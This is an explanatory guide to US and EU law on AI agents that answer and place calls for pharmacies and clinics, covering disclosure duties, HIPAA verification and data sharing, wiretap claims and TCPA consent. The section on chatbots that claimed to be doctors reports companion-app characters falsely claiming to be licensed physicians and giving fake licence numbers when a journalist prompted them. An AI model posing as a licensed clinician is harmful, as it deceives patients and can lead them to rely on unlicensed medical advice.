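| The agent replies that the label lists severe vomiting among the effects of an overdose | AB 3030: she must get the disclaimer and a way to reach a human |
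| The agent transfers her to a nurse | AB 3030: the closing disclaimer is due |

AB 3030 applies when the agent talks about the patient's vomiting, not when the patient mentions it, because the law regulates what the clinic communicates. Even "I'm sorry you've been vomiting, I'll get a nurse" might count as a communication about her health status. The statute doesn't address transfers, but the agent should probably give the closing disclaimer before transferring the call, since it will no longer be on the line when the call ends.

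If a caller first mentions vomiting partway through a call, it is too late to give the notice at the start, where both AB 3030 and Utah's rule for professionals require it. A clinic could argue that a new interaction began when the subject changed, but neither law provides for that. An agent that waits until it detects a clinical subject will always give the notice late, and it will give none if it misses the change of subject. The safer design is to disclose in the greeting of every call, including calls about nonclinical matters such as parking.

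A reminder is still useful when the subject changes. The patient may have been content to discuss a bill with software, but may then assume that a clinician has taken over. Saying "I'm still the AI assistant, not a nurse" corrects that in a few seconds.

The Texas disclosure is due by the date of first treatment, regardless of what is said during a call. A clinic can give new patients the notice with their intake forms. If it had already treated a patient before it installed the agent, the deadline passed before there was anything to disclose. It is sensible to notify existing patients before the agent takes its first call.

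If the nurse later sends a follow-up email drafted by AI, AB 3030 requires no disclaimer as long as she has read and reviewed it. Similarly, under the Commission's guidelines, Article 50's notice isn't required if a human properly reviews the text and is the one corresponding with the patient.

### Chatbots that claimed to be doctors

On 1 May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies under its ordinary medical licensing law. The company's Character.AI service lets people talk with invented characters. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State asks a state court to stop what it calls the unlawful practice of medicine. The licensing act allows an injunction without proof that anyone was injured. A central allegation is that a character gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number.

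Reporters at the news organisation Spotlight PA then tried the same thing on ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. They chose or created doctor characters, described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI* that characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi all gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances.

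A journalist ran this probe on products built for make-believe, and it can't show how often such claims occur in ordinary use. When the reporter asked the Replika character whether it was a doctor, it said it couldn't give advice and recommended a healthcare provider. After the reporter told the character that it was a doctor, it produced a licence number. The character would have passed a test that only asked "are you a doctor?", which suggests that a company should also test its own agent by telling it that it is one. Customers can tell a pharmacy's agent the same thing, as a joke or because they want a firmer answer.

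Private plaintiffs are making related claims. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law when it advised a man on treatment for his mental health.

### What disclosure does to trust and sales

Companies have a commercial reason to disclose late. In a field experiment published in *Marketing Science* in 2019, Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from human staff or from chatbots. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot identified itself before the conversation, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers became curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and empathetic. Disclosing later in the call reduced the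 loss, but a company that did this in Europe would break Article 50.

That figure probably overstates how much disclosure would hurt a pharmacy or clinic. The customers in the experiment hadn't asked for a call and lost nothing by hanging up, whereas someone who calls about a late refill has a reason to stay on the line. The chatbots also followed a tight script and predated today's language models.

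Studies of health messages find smaller but similar effects. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Reis and colleagues showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only the stated source. When people believed an AI had been involved, they rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic and were less willing to follow it. This held even when the label named a physician working with AI, which gives clinics a reason to prefer AB 3030's exception for reviewed messages. In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Cavalier and colleagues had more than 1,400 members of a Duke Health patient panel rate replies to patients' messages. The panel members preferred the AI-drafted replies by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and disclosing the AI's role lowered ratings by about 0.1 points.

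Disclosure can also help a company. In experiments that Mozafari and colleagues published in 2022, disclosure reduced trust when the service mattered a great deal to the customer, but it made customers more likely to stay when the chatbot failed to solve their problem. A pharmacy's agent will often leave problems unsolved because it has to decline many clinical questions.

Lower trust isn't necessarily harmful. The EU rule exists partly to stop people from relying too much on AI, and a customer who doubts an agent's answer about a double dose may call a pharmacist. But these studies measured purchases, ratings and intentions, not whether knowing they were dealing with an AI helped people catch wrong answers. The safety argument for disclosure therefore rests more on reasoning than on evidence, though disclosure can also be justified as a matter of honesty, whatever such studies find.

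### One notice for fifty states

A company that serves the whole country can write one notice strict enough for every state, or vary the agent's behaviour by state. For disclosure, the single notice is usually better. None of the laws above forbids telling customers earlier or more often than required, so the strictest version satisfies the others. The company also can't be sure where a caller is, since someone with an Ohio phone number may be in Utah. And the rules keep changing, as Utah's did in 2025 and 2026.

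A common rule built from these laws would have the agent:

- open with "I'm an AI assistant, not a person" and explain how to reach a member of staff;
- keep that label visible throughout a chat, and repeat the notice at the end of a call;
- give a truthful answer whenever a customer asks or seems unsure;
- never use a clinical title, even if a customer tells it to.

The company would still need a written notice for Texas patients, and sales calls have their own required notices. But eHealth found that callers hung up during long disclaimers, and the Commission warns of "banner blindness", where people stop noticing a label they see everywhere. A short opening line that tells customers only what they need to know is therefore better than a paragraph that cites each law.

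Varying the agent's behaviour by state makes more sense where a state bans the service itself. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Telling customers at the start that they are talking to an AI does not make a banned therapy chatbot lawful in those states, so the company must either switch the function off for customers there or leave it out everywhere. A pharmacy or insurer that never meant to offer therapy loses almost nothing by leaving it out.

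The federal government has not so far replaced this patchwork of state laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asking the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. The administration's later framework for overriding state laws needs Congress to act. *States are writing their own playbook* (Horowitz, 2026) reported in December that federal rules on health AI remained unclear and that states were still setting their own.

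The state duties apply until Congress or a court displaces them. Even a federal law aimed at AI-specific statutes such as AB 3030 might not affect Pennsylvania's case, because that case relies on a licensing act that applies to anyone who practises medicine without a licence.

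## Whom the agent may tell what: identity checks and health data

Before a pharmacy's AI agent can tell a caller when a parcel will arrive, it has to handle identification, authentication and authorisation. In identification, the caller claims to be someone by giving a name and date of birth, and the software finds the matching record. Authentication is proof of that claim, or in the words of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Security and Privacy* (2021), "the corroboration that a person is the one claimed". Authorisation determines what that person may learn or change. A husband who gives his wife's name and birthday has only identified her record. Even if he then proves his own identity, he may have no right to hear about her prescription.

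HIPAA's term for the last part is "authority". In the regulation, "authorization" means a patient's signed permission for uses of her data that the rules don't otherwise allow, such as most marketing.

### What HIPAA requires before an answer

Under section 164.514(h), a covered entity must verify the identity and authority of anyone who requests protected health information, unless it already knows them. *Verifying the Identity and Authority of a Person* (Moore, 2013), a guide for public agencies, adds a third step, finding the provision that permits the disclosure. The regulation prescribes no method for callers. Farrell Fritz, a law firm, summarises federal guidance as requiring "reasonable steps" but no particular form of verification, so a company may choose security questions, one-time codes or a portal login.

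Identity checks can also be too strict. HHS published a final rule on 19 November 2026 that changes how covered entities handle patients' requests for their own records. *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes* (Hellman, 2026) explains that they may not impose unreasonable identity checks, such as notarisation or a single permitted channel, when a less burdensome option is practicable. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027 (GAO, *Department of Health and Human Services*), but covered entities have until 19 July to comply. From then on, they must answer requests within 15 days instead of 30. A patient who tells an agent "I want a copy of everything you have on me" has arguably made such a request, though the company may still require it in writing. If the agent doesn't recognise the request, the 15 days could pass before any employee sees it.

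For people other than the patient, the rules depend on their role. A personal representative has legal power to make the patient's health care decisions, as a court-appointed guardian does, and HIPAA generally treats that person as the patient. Marriage alone does not usually make someone a personal representative. Accountable's *How would a covered entity or health information organization (HIO)* recommends verifying representatives once and issuing them their own credentials, so they never need to use the patient's.

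Relatives and friends without that power come under section 164.510(b). A covered entity may tell them what is directly relevant to their involvement in the patient's care or payment. If the patient is available, she must agree, have a chance to object, or behave in a way that lets the entity reasonably infer that she doesn't object. If she isn't available, the entity may use professional judgment to decide whether telling them is in her best interests. According to eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* (2026), these disclosures are exempt from the formal identity check, and relying on professional judgment satisfies the verification duty.

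That flexibility suits a pharmacist who has known a couple for years. A language model probably can't exercise professional judgment in the regulation's sense, and no provision mentions software. The cautious design lets the agent share information with a relative if the patient has already recorded her permission or agrees during the call, and sends every other request from a relative to staff.

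### How much to disclose, and through which channel

Section 164.502(b) requires a company to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This limit doesn't apply to what the company tells a patient about herself or what it passes to a clinician for her treatment. An agent that transfers the semaglutide customer to a nurse can therefore pass on everything the customer said about the double dose.

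The limit matters more for what the agent retrieves. Covered entities must decide which members of their workforce need which categories of information, and they may not use an entire medical record unless they can specifically justify it. The eCFR text refers to "persons or classes of persons", which fits software awkwardly, but the underlying duty covers every use. An agent answering a delivery question needs only the order and the address. Some developers would load the patient's whole chart into the model's input and instruct the model not to mention the diagnoses. The company has then used the diagnoses even if the agent never mentions them. Retrieving only the delivery record is also safer, because the model then has no diagnoses to disclose.

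Under section 164.522(b), a provider must accommodate a patient's reasonable request to be contacted at another address or by another means, and may not demand a reason. A health plan must accommodate such a request if the person states that disclosure could endanger them. The federal explanation reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* gives the example of a patient who asks her provider to contact her at work because she wants to hide a treatment from her family.

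Patients may also ask a company not to share any information with relatives. The company generally does not have to agree, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Rights to request privacy protection for protected health information* (2013). However, a provider must agree to a patient's request not to tell her insurer about a service if she has paid for it in full herself and no law requires the disclosure.

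Customers usually make these requests in everyday language, such as "please don't ring the house". If the agent agrees but the request is recorded only in the transcript, the texting system and the parcel courier will carry on as before. The agent needs a tool call that writes the preference into a field those systems read.

### A husband, a voicemail and a cloned voice

Suppose the semaglutide customer's husband phones the pharmacy, says who he is, and answers all her security questions correctly. This shows that he knows her well. The pharmacy may still be able to help, because section 164.510(b) specifically allows a reasonable inference that a patient would want someone to collect her prescriptions, but that inference again rests on professional judgment. If the wife has recorded her permission, the agent can tell him that the parcel is late and when it should arrive, but it doesn't need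 to tell him what the parcel contains. If she hasn't, the agent should say that it can't discuss anyone else's account without permission, since "I can't discuss her semaglutide" would reveal what she has been prescribed.

He could also claim to be her. Security questions are weakest against someone like him, who knows her mother's maiden name and probably opens her post. NIST's identity guidelines, which bind federal agencies but not pharmacies, don't accept such questions for authenticating people online. A code sent to the phone number on file is stronger, although some couples share phones. An address change should require the stronger check even though the agent discloses no health information, because whoever opens the redirected parcel learns which drug she takes.

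In a case HHS describes, a hospital employee left a telephone message with a patient's daughter detailing the patient's condition and treatment plan. The employee had called the patient's home number, although the patient had told the hospital to use her work number. HHS found that the message disclosed more than necessary and that the call violated the requirements for confidential communications. The hospital retrained its staff on what a message may contain.

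HIPAA allows voicemails, and HHS suggests leaving only a name, a number and whatever is needed to confirm an appointment or prompt a call back. Under that advice, a message can say that an order is ready but not that the order is semaglutide. An obesity clinic's name can reveal as much as the drug's, so such a clinic may need to leave only a person's first name and a number. An agent that places calls must also tell a recorded greeting from a live person, and the patient from a relative. The simplest safeguard is to keep the drug's name out of the agent's input until the person who answers has passed the identity check.

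A cloned voice can defeat an identity check based on how a caller sounds. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his own voice to pass the voice check on his Lloyds Bank account. If software converts speech to text first, the language model receives only the words, so it may not detect that a 70-year-old patient sounds 25, which a receptionist would notice.

A mismatched voice doesn't prove fraud, though. The caller may have a cold, or may be deaf and using a relay service, in which an assistant speaks the caller's typed words. Hellman notes that the new HHS rule expressly permits disclosures to these assistants. An agent that rejects every mismatched voice would lock out callers the rule protects.

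Attackers also bypass identity checks. In April 2024 HHS warned hospitals about criminals who phoned IT help desks, posed as finance staff using stolen personal details, and asked to enrol a new phone for login codes. A customer service agent can make the same mistake if it lets a caller update the phone number on file and then sends a code to the new number, because the code confirms only that the caller has access to that number.

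A successful identity check may not stay valid throughout a long conversation. If an agent verifies callers only once, as Amazon's does, a wife might prove who she is, ask about an appointment and then pass the phone to her husband. Repeating the check before the agent reveals a drug or changes contact details would catch some of these handovers, but it would also annoy callers who had not passed the phone to anyone.

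### Where one call's data goes

A patient's words may pass through five companies during a single call. The table shows the case where a clinic covered by HIPAA has hired an outside vendor to run the agent and the vendor buys the other services.

| Company | What it receives | Business associate contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Phone carrier | Sound in transit | No, if it only carries the call |
| Speech recogniser | Audio, which it turns into text | Yes |
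| Model provider | The conversation, plus passages from the patient's record | Yes |
| Log store | Recordings, transcripts and tool calls | Yes, even if it can't decrypt them |
| Analytics tool | Transcripts or scores for each call | Yes, unless the data no longer identifies anyone |

The carrier is not a business associate because of the conduit exception, which covers companies that only transport information, as the postal service does. HHS interprets the exception narrowly. A phone company that also stores recordings or transcribes calls no longer qualifies. HHS's guidance also treats cloud storage providers as business associates, even when they hold only encrypted data and no key.

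The clinic signs a business associate contract with the agent's vendor, and the vendor must sign one with each subcontractor that handles the data. The clinic need not contract with the subcontractors itself, but none of them may receive broader rights than the vendor has. In 2016 Raleigh Orthopaedic Clinic in North Carolina paid $750,000 after it gave a contractor the X-rays and related information of about 17,300 patients without such a contract.

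A business associate may use the data only as its contract or the law allows, according to the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Uses and disclosures of protected health information*. It also may not do most things that would be unlawful for the clinic. A clinic can plausibly let its vendor use past calls to improve the clinic's own agent. Training a general model that the vendor sells to other customers serves the vendor, and would normally require either patients' signed authorisation or data that no longer identifies them. Vendors sometimes argue that product improvement falls within an exception for a business associate's "proper management and administration", but that argument is weak when the product is for other customers.

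De-identifying a call is hard. A company can have a qualified expert certify that the risk of identification is very small, or remove 18 types of identifier, including names, phone numbers, most postcodes and all dates more precise than a year. The eCFR list also includes "voice prints" and any other unique identifying characteristic, so it's safest to treat a raw recording as identifiable even with the name bleeped out. The vendor also needs the clinic's permission to de-identify the data.

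When the contract ends, the business associate must return or destroy the health information if feasible. A vendor can delete a folder of call logs, but it can't easily remove one clinic's calls from a model already trained on them. The clinic therefore has to settle, before the first call, whether its calls may be used for training.

Many of these contracts will soon need revision. According to Hellman, the new HHS rule allows a compliant agreement that predates 19 November 2026 to stay in use until as late as 18 January 2028 if nobody renews or modifies it earlier. The grace period covers only the contract's wording, so a vendor that handles patients' requests for records must still meet the shorter deadline from July 2027.

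### Security rules and a breach at a transcription company

HIPAA's Security Rule governs how covered entities and business associates protect electronic health information. Some of its measures are "required" and others "addressable". Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company must adopt each addressable measure where it is reasonable. Where it isn't, the company must document why and use an equivalent measure if that would be reasonable.

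In January 2025 HHS proposed a much stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. It would largely abolish the addressable category, require encryption and multi-factor authentication with few exceptions, and make business associates confirm their safeguards in writing every year. The existing rule still applies. HHS has reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date for final action from May 2026 to July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026) notes that such dates are planning estimates. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) takes the new date as a sign that HHS still means to finalise at least part of the proposal.

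Physicians Practice (2026) warns against spending heavily on measures that may change, but lists multi-factor authentication among those worth adopting now. That seems right, given the 2024 attack on the claims processor Change Healthcare, which affected about 190 million people. The intruders used stolen credentials on a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication.

A smaller breach involved a company whose role was closer to that of an AI agent's vendor. Perry Johnson & Associates, a Nevada company, transcribed doctors' dictation for hospitals. Between late March and early May 2023, an intruder had access to its systems and copied files. The company reported to HHS that the breach affected about 8.95 million people, including patients of Northwell Health in New York and Cook County Health in Illinois. The files held names, birth dates, addresses, record numbers and diagnoses,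 and for some patients, Social Security numbers, test results and medicines. Patients began receiving letters around the start of November, about six months after the intrusion ended.

Few of those patients had probably heard of the company. A vendor that transcribes calls or stores logs for a clinic's agent would hold the same sort of material from many clinics, in the callers' own words. How much a thief can take depends largely on how long the vendor keeps each transcript.

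### Privacy law outside HIPAA

A cash-only telehealth seller or a wellness app can run the same agent without a business associate contract. Three other laws apply instead of HIPAA, and they depend more on what the company promised and what the customer agreed to.

Under the FTC Act, a company must keep its privacy promises. The Health Breach Notification Rule covers vendors of personal health records. These are electronic records that can draw on several sources and are either controlled by the customer or kept mainly for the customer's benefit. Since July 2024 the rule has expressly defined "breach" to include a disclosure the customer did not authorise, even without a hack. A seller whose app combines customers' own entries with pharmacy data could therefore commit a breach by sending chat transcripts to an advertising company without their authorisation.

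The FTC first enforced the rule in February 2023, against GoodRx, which offers drug discounts and telehealth visits. The FTC alleged that GoodRx had promised not to share health information with advertisers and then sent details about people's medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and others. In August 2019, GoodRx had compiled lists of people who bought particular drugs, including heart and blood pressure medicines, and uploaded their email addresses and phone numbers to Facebook to target them with health ads. Its telehealth homepage also displayed a seal suggesting that it complied with HIPAA. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million, without admitting wrongdoing, and accepted a ban on sharing health data for advertising. The ban probably mattered more than the penalty, which was small for a company of its size.

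Washington's My Health My Data Act, in force for most companies since March 2024, goes further by requiring a company to get consent before it collects more health data than it needs for the service the customer asked for. The company must also get separate consent to share the data and a signed authorisation to sell it. The act exempts information that HIPAA protects, but it applies to companies of any size and lets consumers sue. Its definition of biometric data includes voice recordings from which software could extract an identifying template, which probably covers most recorded calls.

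Passing data to a "processor" that follows a binding contract doesn't count as sharing under the Washington act. If the processor goes beyond its instructions, for instance by training its own model on the calls, it takes on the full duties of a regulated company. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation has a similar effect but is simpler, since it covers health data whichever organisation holds it and requires a contract with every processor.

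The new HHS rule will put more copies of patients' records outside HIPAA's protection. It requires covered entities to send records to personal health applications where they can readily do so. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) describes these as consumer apps that no covered entity or business associate manages. Once a record reaches the app, HIPAA generally stops protecting that copy, and an agent inside the app is subject to FTC authority and state law.

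### Recording calls and the wiretap suits

Federal law requires only one party's consent to record a call, so a company can record its own calls unless it does so to commit a crime or a tort. About a dozen states require everyone's consent, at least for some calls. In California, a person recorded unlawfully can claim $5,000 per violation without proving any loss. The state's Supreme Court held in 2006 that California's law protected Californians on calls with an office in Georgia. Companies therefore announce the recording at the start of a call and treat staying on the line as consent.

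That announcement may not cover an AI vendor. California also forbids third parties to read or learn the contents of a communication in transit without everyone's consent, and forbids anyone to help them do so. A party to the conversation doesn't count as an eavesdropper, so the suits depend on whether the vendor is treated as part of the company the customer called or as a third party.

Federal trial judges in California have answered with two conflicting tests. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), the court treated a software supplier as an extension of its client, like a tape recorder, because the supplier did not use the recordings for its own purposes. In *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), another judge asked only whether the supplier was capable of using the communications for its own purposes, because the statute forbids the listening regardless of how the information is later used.

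Judges have let claims against AI vendors proceed under the capability test. In *Ambriz v. Google* (February 2025), Google software transcribed and analysed service calls to Verizon, Hulu and other companies. Google argued that it couldn't use the calls to train its models without its clients' permission. The judge let the case proceed because a company that needs only permission is still capable of using the calls. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (August 2025), an AI agent took a customer's order for a Domino's restaurant. The judge allowed the main claims to continue, citing allegations that the vendor used calls to improve its own products.

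Neither ruling decided that the vendor broke the law, and other defendants have won. In *Gutierrez v. Converse* (July 2025), a federal appeals court upheld judgment for a shoe company whose website chat ran on Salesforce software, because there was no evidence that Salesforce had read the messages in transit. In the Illinois case *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a patient sued instead under federal law over the phone provider RingCentral's AI analysis of her calls. The judge dismissed her claims in January 2026 under an exception for communications providers acting in the ordinary course of business.

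The capability test is too broad because almost any cloud company could misuse what it stores, so the test also threatens ordinary phone systems. The extension test is too narrow. Callers can't see a vendor's contract, and they would have no claim against a listener they never knew about as long as it didn't misuse what it heard. Both tests also assume that two people are talking while a third listens. When an AI agent answers the phone, the caller is talking only to the vendor's software, so it's odd to call that software an eavesdropper.

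A business associate contract doesn't rule out a wiretap claim, because HIPAA regulates the use of health information, while wiretap law protects the caller's right to consent. A contract that bars the vendor from using call data for its own purposes helps under the extension test, and may help under the capability test if the vendor technically can't get round the ban. Consent is the firmer defence. The agent can take a few seconds, before the caller mentions a drug, to say "I'm an AI assistant. We and our technology provider record and analyse this call." A caller who objects needs another way to get help, such as an unrecorded line to staff.

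## Permission to contact customers and to sell to them

When a pharmacy's AI agent phones or texts a customer, rather than answering her call, the company chooses the time and subject and needs permission. How much permission it needs depends mainly on whether the message informs her or tries to sell her something.

### Informational, marketing and mixed messages

An informational message helps with something the customer has already arranged, such as "Your refill arrives on Thursday". A marketing message encourages the customer to buy something, and a mixed message does both. Under the federal telephone rules in eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, the stricter requirements apply to any automated call that "includes or introduces an advertisement", so adding one sentence about a discount turns a delivery notice into marketing.

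An agent can add such a sentence without anyone planning it. An agent instructed to be helpful and mention relevant products may end a call about a late parcel by offering tablets for nausea.

### When an AI voice may call

The TCPA, the federal law on automated calls and texts, applies only to those that a company initiates, not to calls that an agent answers. It covers calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice", and calls or texts from an autodialer. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which writes the TCPA rules, confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) notes that this holds even if a live employee controls the voice.

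This part of the act often doesn't cover texts, because many are sent without an autodialer. An autodialer is equipment that can store or produce phone numbers using a random or sequential number generator, a definition the Supreme Court read narrowly in 2021. A pharmacy that texts patients from its own list usually doesn't use one. So the same reminder can need consent under the TCPA as an AI voice call but not as a text.

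The permission needed for an AI-voice call then depends on the phone line and the content.

| Content of the call | Mobile phone | Home landline |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency affecting health or safety | None | None |
| Information from an ordinary business | Prior express consent | None for up to three calls in 30 days |
| Health care message from a HIPAA covered entity or its business associate | Prior express consent, unless the healthcare exemption applies | None for up to one call a day and three a week |
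| Other marketing | Prior express written consent | Prior express written consent |

A customer normally gives prior express consent by giving the company her number, but only for calls related to the reason she gave it. Prior express written consent is a signed agreement that includes the phone number and clearly authorises marketing by autodialer or artificial voice. It must also state that she doesn't have to sign to buy anything. An electronic signature is enough, and the FCC has accepted voice recordings as signatures. An agent could therefore collect written consent during a call, but it would have to read out those disclosures first, not just ask "Is it OK if we call you with offers?"

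A company that calls without the right consent owes the recipient $500 per call, or her actual loss if that is greater. A court can triple the award to $1,500 if the company broke the law willfully or knowingly. The same amounts apply to texts that the act covers. If an agent makes 10,000 unlawful calls, the company owes $5 million to $15 million, even if no recipient lost money.

### The healthcare exemption

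Healthcare providers may make automated calls and send automated texts to mobile phones without prior consent if they meet every condition in section 64.1200(a)(9)(iv) and the paragraph that introduces it.

| Condition | What it means for a refill message |
|---|---|
| The message costs the patient nothing and doesn't count against her plan's minutes or texts | The pharmacy may need a special arrangement with phone carriers |
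| It goes only to the mobile number the patient provided | A number her husband supplied doesn't qualify |
| It gives the provider's name and contact information, at the start if it is a voice call | The agent names the pharmacy before it says anything else |
| It serves a listed purpose: appointment and exam confirmations or reminders, wellness checkups, hospital pre-registration, pre-operative instructions, lab results, follow-up to prevent readmission, prescription notifications or home healthcare instructions | "Your refill is ready" qualifies |
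| It contains no marketing, billing, debt collection or other financial content, and complies with HIPAA's privacy rules | "Your card was declined" doesn't qualify |
| It is concise, generally one minute or 160 characters at most | Long explanations need consent |
| The provider sends each patient at most one message a day and three a week, counting calls and texts together | The calling and texting systems must share a counter |
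| Every message offers an easy opt-out: a voice or key-press option on answered calls, a toll-free number on voicemail, "STOP" for texts | The agent must offer the opt-out without being asked |
| The provider honours opt-outs immediately | An overnight update is too slow |

The one-minute limit is awkward for an agent that holds conversations. A parallel exemption for banks' fraud alerts allows a longer call when the bank needs to get the customer's response or answer her questions, but the healthcare exemption does not. An agent that spends five minutes asking a patient how she feels therefore fits the exemption poorly, even though the exemption lists wellness checkups. Most companies would do better to get consent at sign-up and treat the exemption as a fallback.

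### What McLaughlin changed

Until 2025, many federal courts treated the FCC's readings of the TCPA as binding. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corp*, a case about unwanted faxes. While the case was pending, the FCC ruled that the TCPA didn't cover faxes received through online services, and the trial judge followed that ruling. The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. According to SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*, trial courts must now interpret the statute for themselves, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect".

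In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the FCC's written-consent rule in *Bradford v. Sovereign Pest Control*. It held that a customer can consent orally even to marketing calls with an artificial voice. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fifth Circuit Holds TCPA Does Not Require Prior Express Written Consent* (2026) notes that the decision covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A company that calls customers nationwide still needs written consent for the other states.

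The Seventh Circuit narrowed a different part of the act, the do-not-call rules. These restrict sales calls, by people or machines, to anyone on a national registry who isn't a recent customer. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) reports that in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*, the court held that people can't sue over texts under the provision for do-not-call violations. The decision doesn't settle whether a text counts as a call under the autodialer ban. The Ninth Circuit held in 2009 that it does.

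McLaughlin probably doesn't threaten the FCC's 2024 ruling on AI voices. Congress banned calls using an "artificial" voice, and a judge who ignored the FCC's view would probably still read that word to cover computer-generated speech. The healthcare exemption is fairly safe too, because the act expressly lets the FCC exempt calls that cost the recipient nothing. The FCC's rules on how customers withdraw consent have less support, because the act doesn't mention withdrawal.

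### "Stop calling me about this"

The FCC rewrote those rules in autumn 2026. It had planned to make any opt-out apply to all of a company's automated calls and texts that need consent, but it twice postponed that requirement and has now dropped it. Wiley's *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026) quotes the order, which the FCC released on 1 October with an effective date of 25 November. It makes two main changes:

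- A company may treat an opt-out from an informational message as covering only "the specific category" of informational message that prompted it.
- A company may name an exclusive way to opt out. The choices are an automated voice or key-press option, a standard reply word such as "stop", or a designated website or phone number. It must clearly disclose its choice in the call or text. A company that doesn't name one must still accept any reasonable method.

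Opting out of a marketing message still ends all automated marketing from the company that sent it. The FCC's September draft, *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), adds that exempt healthcare messages keep their own opt-out rules.

The draft explains that a customer who stopped payment reminders under the old plan might also have lost appointment reminders and fraud alerts without realising it. Banks and consumer advocates agreed, and no commenter opposed a change. Neither the draft nor the rule defines "category", so a company could split refill messages into "refill due", "refill ready" and "refill shipped" and make a customer opt out three times. A category should be one customers would recognise.

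Suppose the pharmacy's AI agent phones the semaglutide customer about a refill, and she says "stop calling me about this". The agent should:

1. Tell her that it will stop calling about refills, and end the call. It shouldn't ask why or move on to another subject. For marketing calls, the regulation requires the opt-out mechanism to disconnect immediately.
2. Make a tool call that records her number, the time, her words and the category.
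3. Record a marketing opt-out as well if the call contained any offer.
4. Make sure the change reaches every system and vendor that contacts her. The deadline is ten business days for calls that rely on consent, but exempt healthcare calls must stop at once.
5. Leave the prescription alone. She has withdrawn permission to call, and hasn't cancelled the drug.

The customer's "this" could mean one parcel or all refills, so the agent should choose the broader meaning. If the customer says only "stop calling me", the agent should stop all automated calls. The rule allows some opt-outs to be read narrowly but does not require it.

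The case is harder if the company has named a key press as the exclusive way to opt out and a customer opts out by speaking. The new rule appears to let the company ignore her, but relying on that would be unwise, because each further call could cost $500 and honouring her request costs almost nothing. An agent that recognises a spoken "stop" is arguably an automated voice option. Under McLaughlin, a judge might also decide that the TCPA lets people withdraw consent in ordinary speech, as a federal appeals court held in 2014.

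The FCC has asked for comments on shortening the ten-day deadline, possibly to seven business days, and on requiring companies to let customers stop all contact at once. Reply comments are due on 28 December.

### When HIPAA requires a signature

A pharmacy that has permission to call a patient may still need her signed authorisation to use her health information to decide what to offer her. HIPAA generally requires this authorisation for marketing, which it defines as a communication that encourages someone to buy or use a product or service. Exceptions to this definition depend largely on who pays for the communication.

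A pharmacy may send refill reminders without the patient's authorisation, even if the drug's manufacturer pays for them, as long as the payment is reasonably related to the cost of sending them. It may also describe its own health-related products or recommend other treatments, unless a third party whose product it mentions pays it to do so.

| Message to the semaglutide patient | HIPAA authorisation? | Under the TCPA |
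|---|---|---|
| "Your refill is ready" | No | Informational |
| The same reminder, with the manufacturer covering the cost | No | Informational |
| The same reminder, with the manufacturer paying the pharmacy a profit | Yes | Informational |
| The reminder plus an offer of the pharmacy's own nausea tablets, with no outside payment | Probably not | Mixed |
| The reminder plus an offer for another company's drug, which that company pays for | Yes | Mixed |
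| The reminder plus a discount on sunglasses | Yes | Mixed |

The fourth message probably needs no HIPAA authorisation, but the offer disqualifies it from the TCPA's healthcare exemption. The pharmacy might still not need written consent, because the FCC requires only ordinary consent when a covered entity delivers a "health care" message. In *Latner v. Mount Sinai* (2018), a federal appeals court applied that exception to a hospital's text about flu shots. A discount on nausea tablets is closer to ordinary retail, so the pharmacy can't count on the same result.

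This exception applies only to HIPAA covered entities and their business associates, so a cash-only telehealth seller outside HIPAA can't use it. The seller needs written consent for an AI-voice marketing call that a hospital might be able to make with ordinary consent.

HIPAA's marketing rule also applies to calls that the patient starts. If she phones about a late parcel, the agent can't use her prescription record to pitch a product whose maker pays the pharmacy, unless she has signed an authorisation. A pharmacist at the counter could make the same pitch without an authorisation, because HIPAA exempts face-to-face marketing, but the health department doesn't treat phone calls as face to face. An authorisation doesn't replace the TCPA consent needed for an automated call, because it covers only the use of her health information.

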